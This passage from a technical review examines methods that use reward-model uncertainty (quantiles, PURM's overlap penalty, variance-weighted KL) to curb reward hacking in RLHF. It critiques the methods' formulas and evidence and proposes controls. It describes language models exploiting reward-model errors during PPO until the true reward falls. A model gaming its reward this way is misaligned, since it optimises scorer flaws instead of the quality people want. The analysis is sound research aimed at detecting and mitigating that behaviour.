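Best-of-N selection usually picks the answer with the highest r, so the predicted spread s has no effect. But r contains errors, and Evans and colleagues' result applies to them, so selection favours the answers that the reward model scores least reliably. For example, suppose 16 answers are equally good, and the error in one score has a standard deviation of 3 while the errors in the others have a standard deviation of 1. The less reliably scored answer has about a 28% chance of being picked, against about 5% for each of the others.

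If s measured this error, the best correction would move each score towards the average. When the true values of a prompt's answers have variance v and a score has error variance e², the best estimate keeps only v/(v + e²) of the score's distance from the average. For example, if the average is 0, v is 1 and e² is 3, a score of −1 should become −0.25. The 10% quantile rule would instead lower it to −3.2, which may be reasonable as caution but is a poor estimate of the answer's quality.

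Pan and colleagues use the same fraction to weight scores in GRPO. Their model learns quantiles from numerical ratings, which avoids the identification problem of votes, and it calibrates its intervals on held-out ratings. The published formula would make the weights too small, because it divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 to get the standard deviation. For a normal distribution it should divide half the width, so the resulting error variance is four times too large.

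To test whether the intervals identified reliable scores, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test answers with the narrowest intervals. On HelpSteer, the model explained 54% of the variation in ratings within this half. The best competing method explained 53% within the half it selected, and a baseline without uncertainty estimates explained 36% within random halves. This is direct evidence that the predicted uncertainty tracks errors in predicted ratings. Pan and colleagues left most of the testing in reinforcement learning to future work.

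*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also replaces the subtracted penalty, but uses a reciprocal discount. The discount combines disagreement within an ensemble of models with uncertainty from simulated human feedback.

### Penalising overlap

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents PURM, a model that learns the spread of each answer's rewards from ordinary preference votes. Like a Gaussian reward model, it gives each answer a normal distribution of rewards. It draws a reward for each answer, passes the difference through the logistic curve, and averages the resulting probability over many draws.

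Although the logistic curve has a fixed width, it hardly sets the unit in practice. The model predicts a 73% vote both for a gap of 1 with no variance and for a gap of 2 with a variance of 3.8 for each answer.

The paper's printed code also differs from its formula. The formula averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm, but the code takes the logarithm of each draw's probability and then averages. If the model wrongly gives the preferred answer a mean score one point below the other's, raising the standard deviation of the difference from 0 to 2 lowers the loss from 1.31 to 1.05 under the formula but raises it to 1.64 under the code. The code's loss rises with the spread whatever the gap between the means, so training would push every spread towards zero. If the experiments used this code, the remaining spreads would mainly reflect how far training had shrunk them.

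PURM's penalty doesn't use the variance directly. Sun, Cheng and colleagues point out that a standard deviation of 10 is tiny if the means are thousands of points apart. They therefore measure how much an answer's distribution overlaps with those of up to 10,000 earlier answers. The overlap between two distributions is

√(2σ1σ2 / (σ1² + σ2²)) × exp(−(μ1 − μ2)² / (4(σ1² + σ2²)))

and the training reward is the answer's mean minus λ times its average overlap, with λ = 10 in the main experiment.

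This penalty varies between answers even if all the variances are equal. Suppose every standard deviation is 0.05 and the earlier means are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer with a mean of 0 then has an average overlap of 0.10 and loses 1.0 point, while an answer with a mean of 2 has an average overlap of 0.014 and loses 0.14 points. The penalty therefore favours answers with unusual scores, including unusually high ones, which seems the opposite of cautious.

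PURM still did well in training. The researchers trained reward models on half of a preference dataset and used a reward model trained on the other half as the "true" reward. They then used PPO to train a three-billion-parameter language model with each reward model. With a Bradley-Terry model, the true reward began to fall after about 1,500 steps. An ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models and a method based on extra training data delayed the fall slightly. PURM delayed it to about 3,000 steps and reached the highest true reward. On RewardBench, PURM beat Bradley-Terry by 1 to 2 percentage points in each of four categories, although another baseline did better than PURM in every category.

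The penalty seems to have caused most of the improvement in PPO. Without the penalty (λ = 0), PURM was only slightly better than Bradley-Terry, and with λ = 100 the language model failed to learn a stable strategy. Sun, Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether the same penalty with one constant standard deviation would have worked just as well. It might have, perhaps by discouraging the language model from producing many answers with similar scores.

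Both of their checks on the uncertainty rely on the overlap, which can rise even if the variances stay the same. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, the overlap rose until half were reversed and then fell. The overlap was also 48% to 110% higher on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than on ordinary chat. In both cases, a model that can't tell good answers from bad will give them similar means, which is enough to raise the overlap.

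### Variance as a brake on training

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) use the variance to control how far the language model can move from its original behaviour. They get the variance in two ways, neither of which involves fitting votes. In one experiment, they trained ten identical reward models on the same data and took the variance of the ten scores, which measures uncertainty about the correct score. In the others, they asked a language model to imagine a diverse population and give a range of scores. A range from a to b gives a variance of (b − a)²/12, which is a rough estimate of how much people disagree.

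Training maximises the average of

R − σ² log(π/π0)

where R is the estimated reward, π is the answer's new probability and π0 its original one. Raising the probability of an answer with a large variance is therefore expensive. According to their Theorem 2.7, the best policy is proportional to π0 × exp(R/(βσ²)), so the ratio of reward to variance determines how much an answer gains.

That solution can't be exact when the variances differ. Adding 3 to every reward raises every policy's average reward by 3, so the best policy stays the same, but the formula gives a different one. The exact solution replaces R with R − ν, where ν is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method still penalizes high variance. If two answers have equal rewards and start at 50% each, and one has a very large variance, that answer's probability falls to about 18%.

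For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-weighted version. Average rewards were statistically indistinguishable, but weighting made the variance of the results between runs 2.5 to 9 times smaller. The share of runs that did no better than the original language model fell from 29% to 5% with the ensemble of ten reward models, but only from 48% to 41% with one of the prompted reward models.

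A stronger penalty on all answers for departing from the original model might have had the same effect. In the algorithm as published, ordinary PPO multiplies log(π/π0) by 1, while the new version multiplies it by σ². If the prompted model gives a range of 20 points, σ² is 33, which keeps the language model much closer to its original behaviour. When the researchers shrank the scoring range from 1–100 to 1–10, the advantage in stability fell from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8. They attributed this to smaller differences between the variances, but the average variance probably fell too, which would weaken the penalty. A fair control would give every answer the same σ², set to the average.

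### Is the variance right, or only useful?

A variance penalty can improve training even if the variances are wrong. Suppose the reward model's errors have a variance of 1, and another quantity has a correlation of 0.5 with them. Subtracting the right multiple of that quantity lowers the error variance to 0.75, whatever the quantity measures. If the reward model overrates long answers, subtracting a multiple of each answer's length would help in the same way. Hahami and colleagues similarly point out that a developer who adjusts the penalty's weight until training goes well may be compensating for badly calibrated variances.

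The penalty can also make the language model change less during training if s is strongly correlated with r, as in the Gaussian model that Fang and colleagues trained without anchors. If s rises by 0.3 for every unit of r, the 10% quantile score is 0.62r plus a constant. The ranking of answers is unchanged, but the gaps between their scores shrink by 38%, which has the same effect on the ideal policy as raising β by about 60%. Reward hacking may therefore appear later even though s contains no information beyond r.

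A braking effect can't explain results that depend only on how answers are ranked, such as Siththaranjan and colleagues' finding that low quantiles selected fewer harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, or Fang and colleagues' finding that low quantiles improved best-of-N choices. Fang and colleagues showed this only for their anchored model, so it isn't evidence that variances learned from votes alone would help.

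A developer could test whether the variance acts as a brake by retraining with s replaced by its average among answers with the same r, and adjusting β so that the language model moves equally far from its original behaviour. The shuffling test suggested earlier for vote predictions can also detect simple proxies here. If the variances delay reward hacking just as long after being shuffled among answers with similar means and lengths, the benefit doesn't come from knowing which answers are uncertain.
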